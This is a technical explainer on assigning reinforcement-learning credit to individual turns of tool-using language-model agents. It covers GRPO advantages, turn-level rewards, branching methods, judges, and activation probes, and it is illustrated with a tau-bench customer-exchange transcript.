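# Internal reward models for multi-turn language-model agents: assigning credit to individual turns

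## How a language-model agent is trained over many turns

A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a customer database or a search engine. It works on a task in turns. In each turn, the model produces some text, a tool or a person responds, and the response is added to the model's input. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make its behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Each attempt usually gets a single score at the end, which makes it hard to tell which turns helped. An internal reward model is a proposed remedy that scores each turn separately, using the agent's own computation instead of an outside judge.

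Credit assignment is the general problem of working out how much each part of an attempt contributed to the result. Work on it for language models is recent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey covering January 2024 to July 2026, lists 56 papers that propose a method.

### One customer, one order

A real transcript helps define the terms. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents. Its retail part gives the agent fifteen tools, a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, and written store rules. A second language model plays the customer.

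In one attempt, with GPT-4o as the agent, a customer named Yusuf Rossi starts by saying he wants to exchange a couple of items from an order. The agent asks for his email address. Rossi would rather not share it and gives his name and zip code instead, which the agent uses to look up his user ID. He then asks to exchange his keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent fetches the order and the list of available keyboards, agrees on a model with him and submits the exchange. Rossi then asks to exchange the second item for a thermostat that works with Google Home. The agent finds one, gets his confirmation and submits another exchange, but the database returns an error. The store's rules allow only one exchange call per order, so the agent needed to submit both items together. The agent transfers Rossi to human staff, and the attempt fails.

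A *turn* is one output of the agent (any written reasoning plus a tool call or a reply) together with the response it gets. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of agent records, divides conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in the same way but calls each one a "step". By this count, Rossi's conversation has fourteen turns. The user lookup is turn 2, the order lookup is turn 4, and the premature exchange is turn 8.

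The whole record, from the first turn to the last, is a *trajectory*, and producing one is a *rollout*. The *prefix* of a turn is everything in the trajectory before it. In symbols, a trajectory is

$$\tau = (x, y_1, o_1, y_2, o_2, \ldots, y_T, o_T)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_k$ is the agent's output at turn $k$ and $o_k$ is the response. The prefix of turn $k$ is then $p_k = (x, y_1, o_1, \ldots, y_{k-1}, o_{k-1})$. At turn 8 the prefix already held the store rules, Rossi's remark about a couple of exchanges, and an order record listing both the keyboard and the thermostat. The agent had what it needed to avoid the mistake.

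The *policy* is the language model being trained. Given the prefix $p_k$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y_k \mid p_k)$ to each possible next output $y_k$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. (Yao and colleagues also use "policy" for the store's rules, but here it always means the model.) Because the agent samples its outputs from these probabilities, two attempts at the same task can go quite differently.

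Finally, the agent receives an *outcome reward*, a single score when the attempt ends. In τ-bench, the score is 1 if the final database matches the one correct result and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires, and 0 otherwise. Rossi's attempt scores 0. The check is fast and objective but somewhat coarse. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can score 1 while breaking a rule, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

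Agents have become better at this kind of work. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail attempts in 2024. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected τ²-bench leaderboard runs in which eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded in 3,134 of 4,029 retail attempts, or 78%. The two benchmarks differ, so the comparison is approximate.

### From a reward to an update

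Reinforcement learning turns rewards into changes in the policy by way of the *advantage*: how much better an action or an attempt did than expected. The expectation matters because a reward of 1 carries little news on a task that the agent nearly always solves, and a good deal on one that it nearly always fails. In its basic form the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k A_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid p_k)\Big]$$

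where $J$ is the average reward that training tries to raise. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid p_k)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make output $y_k$ more probable. The advantage $A_k$ multiplies it. A positive advantage therefore raises the probability of what the agent did, a negative one lowers it, and a larger number means a bigger push.

The expected result has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and still common algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without a critic. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and uses the group's average as the expectation:

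$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group vary.

Suppose the agent attempts Rossi's task four times and succeeds once. Attempt 2 in the table is the real transcript; the other three are invented for illustration.

| Attempt | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
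|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both items go into one exchange call | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | The keyboard goes in alone, and the database refuses the thermostat | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Both items go in together, but with the wrong keyboard | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | The agent passes Rossi to human staff right after the user lookup | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the successful attempt and 0.0625 for each of the three failures. These average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Some descriptions of GRPO, including Zhang's, leave out the division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 without changing the signs or the order.

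To limit how much the policy changes, the full algorithm clips the update once the new policy's probability for a token has moved too far from the probability under which the agent sampled it. It also penalises the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model. Neither step affects how GRPO divides credit within an attempt.

*DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output. For a mathematics problem, the output is one continuous solution. For an agent, it is everything the model wrote over the whole trajectory. Tool results and the customer's replies get no update because the model did not write them. Every token the model wrote in attempt 2 therefore receives −0.58, including those in the correct user lookup at turn 2, the correct order lookup at turn 4 and the exchange at turn 8 that made the attempt fail. If attempt 1 had contained a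 pointless question to the customer, that question would have received +1.73. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who train agents on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, likewise observe in *Not Every User Says It All* that a turn that asks for a missing date gets the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search.

Scoring intermediate turns does not fix this by itself. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. A terminal reward scores only the final result, a delayed reward adds the intermediate scores to the final one and gives the total at the end, and a per-turn reward keeps each score attached to its turn. With a delayed reward, a good lookup raises the attempt's total, but GRPO still spreads that total evenly over every token. Only the per-turn reward, also called a *turn-level reward*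 or dense reward, lets training treat turn 4 and turn 8 differently.

### Reading the agent's own computation

One way to assign a reward to each turn is to score it using the network that produced it. Language models process text in layers. At each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of often several thousand numbers that encodes what the network has computed about that token in its context. The hidden state of a turn's last token can contain information from both the turn and all the text before it, so it is a natural place to look for a summary of both.

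*Attention weights* control how information moves between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and these weights set how much each contributes to the token's next hidden state. For example, while the agent writes an exchange call, a head might put most of its weight on the order record and very little on the store rules. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) reduces each head to four numbers: its largest weight, the spread of its weights, the share that goes to the prefix and the share that stays within the current turn. Hidden states and attention weights together are often called activations.

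To get from activations to a score, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to detect one property from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a way of studying what each layer of a network contributes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

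$$s = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and the function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for Rossi's kind of task, one would collect many turns, label each as correct or incorrect, store the hidden state at the end of each, and fit the weights so that correct turns score high. Fitting the probe does not change the agent. Running it afterwards takes very little extra computation, since the agent computes its hidden states anyway. If the probe predicts the labels well, the activations contain something that tracks them, but this could be a property that merely tends to accompany correctness.

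The usual measure of a probe is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random correct turn above a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct turns score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect turns score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct turn scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank incorrect turns higher, so using it as a reward would favor them. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on their size, so a probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor reward.

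### Three families of internal reward

An internal reward model computes its score from the agent's own activations, the probabilities the agent assigns, or estimates the agent learns along with the task. An external reward model is a second model, either another language model that grades each turn or a separate reward network trained on graded examples, and the developer has to run it throughout training. Internal methods fall into three families.

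Probes on activations are the most literal kind of internal reward model. Kim and colleagues train their probe on labelled turns before reinforcement learning starts, and add a correction for mistakes earlier in the conversation.

Another approach assigns credit based on how the agent's predictions change from one turn to the next. *A²TGPO* (2026) credits each turn with the change it causes in the probability that the policy assigns to the known correct answer. *InfoPO* (2026) does not need a correct answer. It compares the probability of the agent's next action given the real response with its probability when the response is hidden. In Rossi's conversation, the agent follows the order lookup with a request for product 1656367028, a number it could only have found in the order record. That request would be very improbable if the record were hidden, so turn 4 would earn a lot of credit.

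The remaining family of methods learns its scores from outcomes while the agent trains. A *value estimate* predicts the final reward from the trajectory so far, so a turn that raises the prediction gets positive credit. An *implicit reward* uses a second language model, trained to rank whole trajectories according to their outcomes. A turn scores well if this model assigns the agent's words a higher probability than a fixed reference model does. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) alternates between updating this scorer and updating the agent. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also updates the scorer during training and adds up its token scores within each turn. Calling the scorer "internal" is a stretch because it is a separate network, but it belongs with the other methods because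 it needs neither a judge nor labels for individual turns.

All of these methods rely on some information from outside the agent. Probes need labelled turns in advance, *A²TGPO* needs the correct answer to every training question, and value estimates and implicit rewards need enough finished attempts to learn from. *InfoPO* can score a turn without any of these, but it combines its scores with the outcome reward during training.

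Most of the evidence comes from tasks where software can check the result. Kim and colleagues use two collections of tool-use tasks, and Wei and colleagues use search and games. The agent benchmarks Zhang lists are mainly web navigation, tool use, coding and simulated worlds. Fewer studies cover conversation. Wang and colleagues study mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical advice, and note that it is often unclear what makes a single conversational turn good.

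When a language model plays the user, it tends to be unusually helpful. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by GRPO with a simulated customer who stated every detail, and it then solved 53.9% of the retail tasks. When they blanked out roughly 40% of the customer's sentences, the same agent solved 41.2%. Results with cooperative simulated users may therefore overstate how well an agent would do with real customers, whatever the method of assigning credit.

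## Why one reward at the end is hard to learn from

A single final reward has to cover far more decisions in an agent's task than in a mathematics problem. Zhang gives typical sizes for one attempt:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Simulated housework and online shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
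| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

The survey covers 56 credit-assignment methods, of which 31 apply to agents, 21 to single-answer reasoning and 4 to teams of agents. The methods address four problems with a single final reward: many groups of attempts produce no update, individual turns get credit of the wrong sign, noise builds up over long attempts, and training has to wait for each attempt to finish.

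### Each turn as a decision

Wei and colleagues model the agent's work as a turn-level Markov decision process, the standard description of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. The *state* at turn $k$ is the prefix $p_k$, and the *action* is the agent's output $y_k$. (Wei and colleagues count the environment's response as part of the action.) A *transition* rule determines how the response $o_k$ leads to the next prefix. Each turn has a reward $R_k$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 can make later rewards count for less. Training tries to maximise

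$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^k R_k\Big]$$

With a terminal reward, $R_k$ is zero until the last turn. Delayed and per-turn rewards add up to the same total, so in principle they favour the same policies.

Two more quantities help define good credit. The value $V(p_k)$ is the average final reward the agent would get if it continued from the prefix $p_k$ with its current policy. $Q(p_k, y_k)$ is the same average once the agent has produced the output $y_k$. The advantage of a turn, $Q(p_k, y_k) - V(p_k)$, is how much the output changed this average.

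The placement of rewards can matter a great deal even with two turns. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions by searching Wikipedia once and then replying. The untrained base model gave exactly the right answer 4.7% of the time. After GRPO with a terminal reward, it scored 0% and no longer made working searches. It reached 33.5% when the reward at the end also counted successful searches, and 50.1% when the same rewards were each given at the turn they applied to. The first gain mostly reflects extra information about what a good search is. The second is better evidence for turn-level credit, since only the placement changed.

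### Groups without a difference

GRPO learns from differences within a group. If all four attempts at a task fail, the group's average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy does not change. The same happens if all four succeed. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts ties with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a success rate of 18%, this is 0.18⁴ + 0.82⁴, or about 45% of groups of four. At 5% it is about 81%.

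| Success rate | Groups of 4 that tie | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 18% | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 78% | 37% | 14% | 2% |

The last row uses the success rate of recent models on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. Strong agents also lose groups to ties, mainly on tasks they always solve. Real losses are usually higher than the formula gives because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that never solves half of its tasks and solves the other half 36% of the time still averages 18%, but 59% of its groups of four tie.

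Larger groups help, but they require proportionally more attempts. *Z-1* (2026), a method for training robots, uses smaller groups and compensates by putting more tasks in each training batch. A turn-level reward can help without extra attempts, since two failed attempts may still contain turns of different quality.

### Credit with the wrong sign

When a group does produce an update, GRPO applies the same advantage to every turn of an attempt. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split this shared advantage into three parts. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, and writing $\mu$ for the average reward on the task,

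$$R - \mu = \underbrace{R - Q(p_k, y_k)}_{\text{later events}} + \underbrace{Q(p_k, y_k) - V(p_k)}_{\text{this turn}} + \underbrace{V(p_k) - \mu}_{\text{earlier events}}$$

Only the middle part describes the turn itself. Yusuf Rossi's exchange request from the previous section, with an average success rate of 25%, illustrates the effect the other two can have. The values of $V$ and $Q$ below are invented.

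| Turn | $V$ | $Q$ | Result | Later events | This turn | Earlier events | Credit given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order lookup, failed attempt | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Premature exchange, failed attempt | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pointless question, successful attempt | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | +0.55 | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

For the lookup and the pointless question, earlier and later events outweigh the turn's own contribution and reverse the sign of its credit.

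Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these mistaken pushes. In *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that a failure on a task with success rate $p$ then gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If the agent solves a task three times out of four, every turn of the failed attempt gets −1.73, even though the failure may have been little more than bad luck.

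### Noise over long attempts

Over enough attempts, most of this wrong credit averages out. For a given output at turn $k$, good luck later in some attempts cancels out bad luck in others. Earlier events contribute the same amount whatever the agent does at turn $k$, so on average they do not favour one output over another. The practical question is how many attempts this takes.

Suppose one turn decides the result and the others are irrelevant. Each irrelevant turn still gets the full advantage, so training makes its actions more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. These updates average to zero, but if they are similar in size and uncorrelated, their variances add. A hundred irrelevant turns then produce a hundred times the variance of one without adding any useful signal, so averaging the noise down to the same level takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

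This is a simplified case. The actual variance also depends on the baseline, which attempts the agent produces, and how the updates for different turns are related. Zhang says at one point that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse over 100 turns than over one, but elsewhere rejects any universal multiplier based on length. The survey also describes a study called RAGEN, in which agents trained on a single final reward fell into an "echo trap", repeating safe actions such as the same tool call with the same inputs. Zhang attributes this to a signal too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

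### Waiting for the result

When the only reward comes at the end, training also takes a lot of computation for each piece of feedback. In one SWE-bench set-up that Zhang cites, the average attempt took 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes a fatal mistake at turn 3, it may continue for another 60 turns before it gets its only reward, a 0.

Long waits can also make the data stale. To keep their hardware busy, developers often run many attempts in parallel and update the policy as the short ones finish. Li and colleagues point out that a long attempt may then come from an older version of the policy than the one it is used to update. An exact correction multiplies the ratios of new to old probability for every token in the attempt. If each ratio is just 1.001, the product over 10,000 tokens is about 22,000. GRPO's usual clipping applies to each token separately, and a ratio of 1.001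 is too close to 1 to be clipped, so the accumulated drift goes uncorrected.

### Comparing turns from the same state

The most direct way to estimate a turn's advantage is to try several outputs from the same prefix and compare the results. Comparing attempts at the same turn number is a poor substitute, because by turn 5 one agent may have found the order while another is still asking for a name. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing by turn number produces a systematic error that grows as the attempts diverge.

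Trying alternatives at every turn requires many rollouts. Eight attempts of 50 turns have 400 starting points, and seven more continuations from each would add 2,800 rollouts. Wei and colleagues' version of GRPO branches again within each branch, which requires $G^{T-1}$ attempts for $T$ turns with $G$ outputs per turn. For four outputs per turn and the fourteen turns of Rossi's conversation, that is about 67 million attempts.

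*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that compares actions the agent took from the same state. The researchers run eight attempts at a task and search these attempts for identical environment states, such as the same web page. They score each action taken from a repeated state by the discounted reward that followed it, then subtract the average score for that state to get a turn-level advantage. They add this to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

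One of their examples comes from WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right item and succeeds. In another, it clicks to the next page of results and fails. If the purchase comes one step after the right click and the discount factor is 0.95, the three actions on the results page have returns of 0.95 for the right item, 0.857 for the wrong one and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their average of 0.602 gives advantages of +0.348, +0.255 and −0.602. The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

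With Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO raised success from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.2% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. Comparing steps that share a state added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. The method depends on states that recur exactly, and Fang and colleagues found that 30–36% of steps on ALFWorld matched no other step and so got no turn-level signal. Customer conversations should match even less often because their wording varies freely. The agent can also reach the same web page having learned different things, since its full prefix includes everything it read on the way.

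Both follow-up papers try to relax the exact match. Fang and colleagues compare each step with all the attempts at the same task at that step, giving more weight to those with similar wording. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method achieved a 90.6% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 85.2% for GiGPO. Yao, Fu and colleagues merge matching or similar states into a graph and estimate each state's value from everything that followed it in any attempt. A turn's credit is the change in value between the state before it and the state after it. A wrong click therefore no longer gets credit just because one attempt recovered from it, as long as other attempts reached the same item page and didn't recover. Looser matching brings back some of the original risk, because two states with similar wording can require different actions.

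### Branching from the middle of an attempt

Tree-based methods deliberately create attempts that share a prefix. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Tree-GRPO, in which the agent completes a few attempts and the algorithm then picks random turns from which to branch. Each branch reuses everything before the fork, so on average it requires generating half as much text as a full attempt. Two initial attempts with two branches each therefore yield six attempts, while the agent generates, on average, only as much text as in four full ones.

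The tree also provides some turn-level credit. Suppose three attempts share their first three turns and only one succeeds. Their advantages within the tree are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that shared turns accumulate credit from all the attempts that descend from them. The contributions to the first three turns therefore roughly cancel, while turns after the fork keep their own branch's advantage. Tree-GRPO also compares attempts across all the trees for the same task, because a tree with only a few branches gives an unreliable average.

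Ji and colleagues tested these parts separately on questions that require several searches. With Qwen2.5-3B and a budget of four attempts per question, ordinary GRPO scored 31.8. Using the tree only to get more attempts raised the score to 33.8, and adding the comparison within each tree raised it to 36.8. Training collapsed when they used only the within-tree comparison. The tree helped most when the budget was small. It raised the score from 14.9 to 31.6 with a budget of two attempts, and from 33.9 to at most 37.3 with a budget of sixteen.

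Random forks often land on turns that do not matter. *AT2PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) branches where the agent was least certain, measured by how improbable its own words were on average, with a penalty for branching repeatedly from one place. It then passes the final rewards back up the tree, so each turn's value is a weighted average of its branches' values. Together with a turn-level version of the update, this improved on the best earlier method by up to 1.84 points on average across seven search benchmarks. Zong and colleagues also found Tree-GRPO highly unstable on Qwen3 models, with some runs collapsing early.

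However, an agent's uncertainty at a turn doesn't always match how important that turn is. If the agent confidently submits Rossi's keyboard exchange on its own, that turn ruins the attempt but will rank low on the list of places to branch.

RTPO branches at every turn instead. Li and colleagues run one full attempt and save a snapshot of the environment before each turn. Training starts with the last turn and works backwards. At each turn, they restore the snapshot, sample several alternatives from the current policy, run each to the end and compare the final rewards. The alternatives share the same earlier turns, so those turns can't explain differences in reward. The data is also not stale, because the current policy generates every alternative. For a fourteen-turn attempt, sampling three alternatives at each turn requires 315 new turns, about as many as 22 full attempts.

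Using fresh data instead of reusing old continuations raised the number of correct answers on GAIA, a benchmark for research assistants, from 24 to 30 out of 103, but made almost no difference on the larger HLE exam (254 against 261 out of 2,096). Across eight benchmarks, RTPO averaged 61.7 and GRPO 53.7. Part of that gap comes from RTPO's use of the same context in rollouts and training. When Li and colleagues removed this difference to isolate credit assignment, RTPO averaged 79.1 on four mathematics benchmarks, one point above the best competing method, though a single problem is worth 3.3 points on two of those benchmarks.

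All branching methods assume that the agent can return to an earlier point. This is easy when the only tool is a calculator or a fixed copy of Wikipedia. But a live website may have changed, and the agent can't take back an email it has sent. Feeding the old text back into the model restores what the agent saw, but not the state of a database or a customer's mood. Zhang shows that when such hidden state matters, it may be impossible to tell from a written record whether an action helped or hurt.

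In dialogue, researchers avoid this problem by simulating the user. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) train an emotional-support agent in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*. They restore a simulated user's mental state, try four replies, and continue each conversation for one to three turns to see whether the user improves. Credit then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces a real person's reactions.

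### Judges and separately trained critics

A developer can avoid rerunning the environment by having a second language model grade each turn. For Rossi's conversation, the judge would receive the store rules and the record, and should mark the premature exchange as a mistake. Wei and colleagues use such a judge in their later search experiments, and Zhang describes several others. TARL uses a judge to score turns during training and reports an improvement of more than 6% in the pass rate on τ-bench, though it also mixes mathematics problems into the training. CriticSearch has the judge grade turns after the attempt is over and also gives it the correct answer.

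The approach relies on the judge recognising a good turn from the text. This is often possible for a calculation, but the quality of a search query may depend on results that nobody has seen yet. Showing the judge the final result helps with that, but the judge may then credit a turn that was merely followed by good luck. When the agent's own model does the judging, as in the CAPO method, it may also overrate its own work. Grading every turn separately in eight attempts of fourteen turns takes 112 calls, and each call has a long prefix to process.

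A *process reward model* is a network that developers train specifically to score intermediate steps. In mathematics, they often label a step by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. For agents, this would mean rerunning the environment from every turn. AgentPRM, in Zhang's account, avoids this with temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each state towards the estimate for the next:

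$$V(p_k) \leftarrow V(p_k) + \alpha\big[R_k + \gamma V(p_{k+1}) - V(p_k)\big]$$

If the current estimate is 0.3, the next is 0.5, there is no reward yet, $\gamma$ is 1 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, the current estimate rises to 0.32. Over many attempts, information about the final result spreads back to earlier turns. Zhang reports that AgentPRM needed about an eighth as many samples as training on repeated continuations. This reduction depends on the later estimates being roughly right, because their errors spread back too. A scorer may also become less accurate as the agent changes and produces turns unlike those the scorer was trained on.

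As Zhang describes it, SWEET-RL gives its critic the correct answer and the rest of the trajectory during training, while the agent works only from the ordinary prefix. The critic's scores determine which turns the agent should prefer. In a shop, such a critic could compare a proposed exchange with the correct final database. This requires a correct answer for every training task, which open-ended conversations rarely have. The extra information can also make the critic's scores unfair. If a customer has not yet mentioned a second item, submitting the first exchange may be reasonable, even though the rest of the conversation shows that it will cause the attempt to fail.

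## What activations reveal about a turn, and how earlier errors distort it

A probe on the agent's activations doesn't need judges or reruns, but it can serve as a reward only if the activations depend on how good a turn is. Several studies find that they do, mostly for models that answer a single question. An agent's turns are harder to score because the text before them often contains the agent's own mistakes, and because a probe can do well in tests just by recognising which tasks are easy.

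### Hidden states and the chance of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small two-layer network to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer would be right. They then kept only the inputs with the largest weights, less than 1% of the numbers in the hidden state, and the predictions stayed about as good. They call these inputs "value neurons".

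These value neurons carry some information before the model has written anything. Across four models and two benchmarks, their AUROC at that point averaged 0.67, against 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole hidden state. Question length alone reached 0.62 and beat the value neurons on the smallest model, so the neurons may partly measure how hard the question is. At the end of the response, their AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

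A second group of neurons is closer to what turn-level credit requires. Xu and colleagues divided solutions into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success before and after each one by sampling several completions. They trained another network to predict the change. When they used it to choose each next step from four candidates, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. They trained and tested the predictor only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so the predictor's measured accuracy is weak evidence of how well it works on ordinary steps.

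Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, in one early layer at a time. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Accuracy evidently depends on these neurons, but that does not prove they represent value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

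Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, compared hidden states across different correct attempts at the same mathematics problem. The average cosine similarity between these states was about 0.4 in the middle of the reasoning and about 0.84 just before the answer (1 means they point in the same direction). But correct attempts share the same final answer, so the similarity may reflect the answer rather than its correctness.

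### Where attention goes

*Lookback Lens* (2024) uses attention weights to detect statements that the supplied text does not support. For each attention head, it compares the average weight on prompt tokens, $\bar A_p$, with the average weight on tokens the model has written so far, $\bar A_r$. *LEMON* (2026) explains this measure in detail.

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar A_p}{\bar A_p + \bar A_r}$$

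A low ratio means the model draws mainly on its own recent words, which makes an unsupported statement more likely. But the ratio also depends on length. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on a 300-token prompt and 40% on 20 tokens of response. The average weight per token is 0.002 for the prompt and 0.02 for the response, so the ratio is only 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.02), or about 0.09, although most of the weight goes to the prompt. *Lookback Lens* uses a classifier to combine the ratios, which needs about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples.

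Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each head spreads its attention. For one token, the spread is $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. It is 0 if all the weight is on one token, and 0.75 if four tokens share it equally. They reason that training sharpens attention on material the model has learned, so widely spread attention should accompany wrong answers.

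The average over all heads, which uses no labels, had an AUROC of 0.736 across five datasets. A classifier trained on the separate heads reached 0.867 on new questions from the same dataset. A hidden-state probe scored almost the same (0.868), and lookback ratios scored 0.818. But on other datasets, the trained classifier did no better than the untrained average. The untrained lookback ratio was even less consistent, with an AUROC of 0.719 on trivia but 0.376 on mathematics, where a high ratio tended to accompany wrong answers.

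### Mistakes in the prefix

These studies score the answer to one question. In a multi-turn task, however, each turn follows the agent's earlier turns, any of which may be wrong. Kim and colleagues call a prefix *contaminated* if it contains a mistaken thought or tool call. In Yusuf Rossi's conversation, the premature exchange at turn 8 contaminates the prefix of each of the six turns after it. Contaminated prefixes are common during reinforcement learning, because the agent is still making the mistakes that training should remove.

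A mistake in the prefix separates two properties of a turn that usually occur together. *Belief-consistency* is whether the turn fits the prefix, even if the prefix is wrong. *Grounded correctness* is whether the turn actually advances the task. Suppose the agent had written at turn 7 that it would exchange Rossi's keyboard now and the second item later. Submitting the keyboard alone at turn 8 would be wrong, even though it fits this plan. The agent could correct the mistake by asking about the second item first, which would contradict the plan but advance the task. A turn that corrects an earlier mistake is a *repair turn*.

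When the earlier turns contain no errors, a turn that is consistent with them is usually also correct, so a probe trained only on such examples cannot learn to tell consistency from correctness. Kim and colleagues expect hidden states to reflect consistency more than correctness, because language models first learn by predicting the next word of existing text, which rewards a coherent continuation whether or not it is true.

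Rewarding belief-consistency would discourage the turns that could rescue a failing attempt. The outcome reward may still reinforce these turns, but only when the attempt then does better than the others in its group.

### Rewriting one earlier turn

Kim and colleagues studied how mistakes affect probes, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and records from two benchmarks. GTA has 229 tasks with real tools, such as text recognition and web search. ToolBench covers more than 16,000 web services, and they sampled 1,000 of its records. They limited the records to between three and eight turns and used 80% for training, leaving 46 from GTA and 200 from ToolBench for testing.

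The probe scores the last turn of each record. Kim and colleagues picked one earlier turn at random and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite it to contain one of four types of error, each about equally common. The examples below are invented.

| Type of error | What the rewritten turn does | Example with Rossi's order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | Draws a wrong but plausible conclusion | The agent decides that each item needs its own exchange |
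| Tool misuse | Uses the wrong tool or the wrong arguments | The agent looks up a different order |
| Misread observation | Misstates what a tool returned | The database lists a keyboard as unavailable, and the agent offers it |
| Stale memory | Relies on information that later turns contradict | Rossi changes his choice of keyboard, and the agent keeps the first one |

The researchers trained five linear probes on clean prefixes only. They then ran the model over a clean and a contaminated version of each record and compared the probes. The scored turn is word-for-word the same in both versions.

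| Probe | Source of its inputs | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token | Hidden state of the turn's final token, last layer | 3,584 |
| Mean-pooled | Average hidden state over the turn's tokens, last layer | 3,584 |
| Multi-layer | Hidden state of the final token, last four layers | 14,336 |
| Attention | Largest weight, spread, share on the prefix and share within the turn, for each head in the last layer | 112 |
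| Hidden + attention | Last-token and attention inputs together | 3,696 |

The hidden-state probes did better than the attention probe on clean prefixes, but their AUROC fell sharply when the prefix was contaminated. The attention probe's AUROC fell much less. Combining both kinds of input in one probe did not solve the problem, because the hidden-state inputs could dominate.

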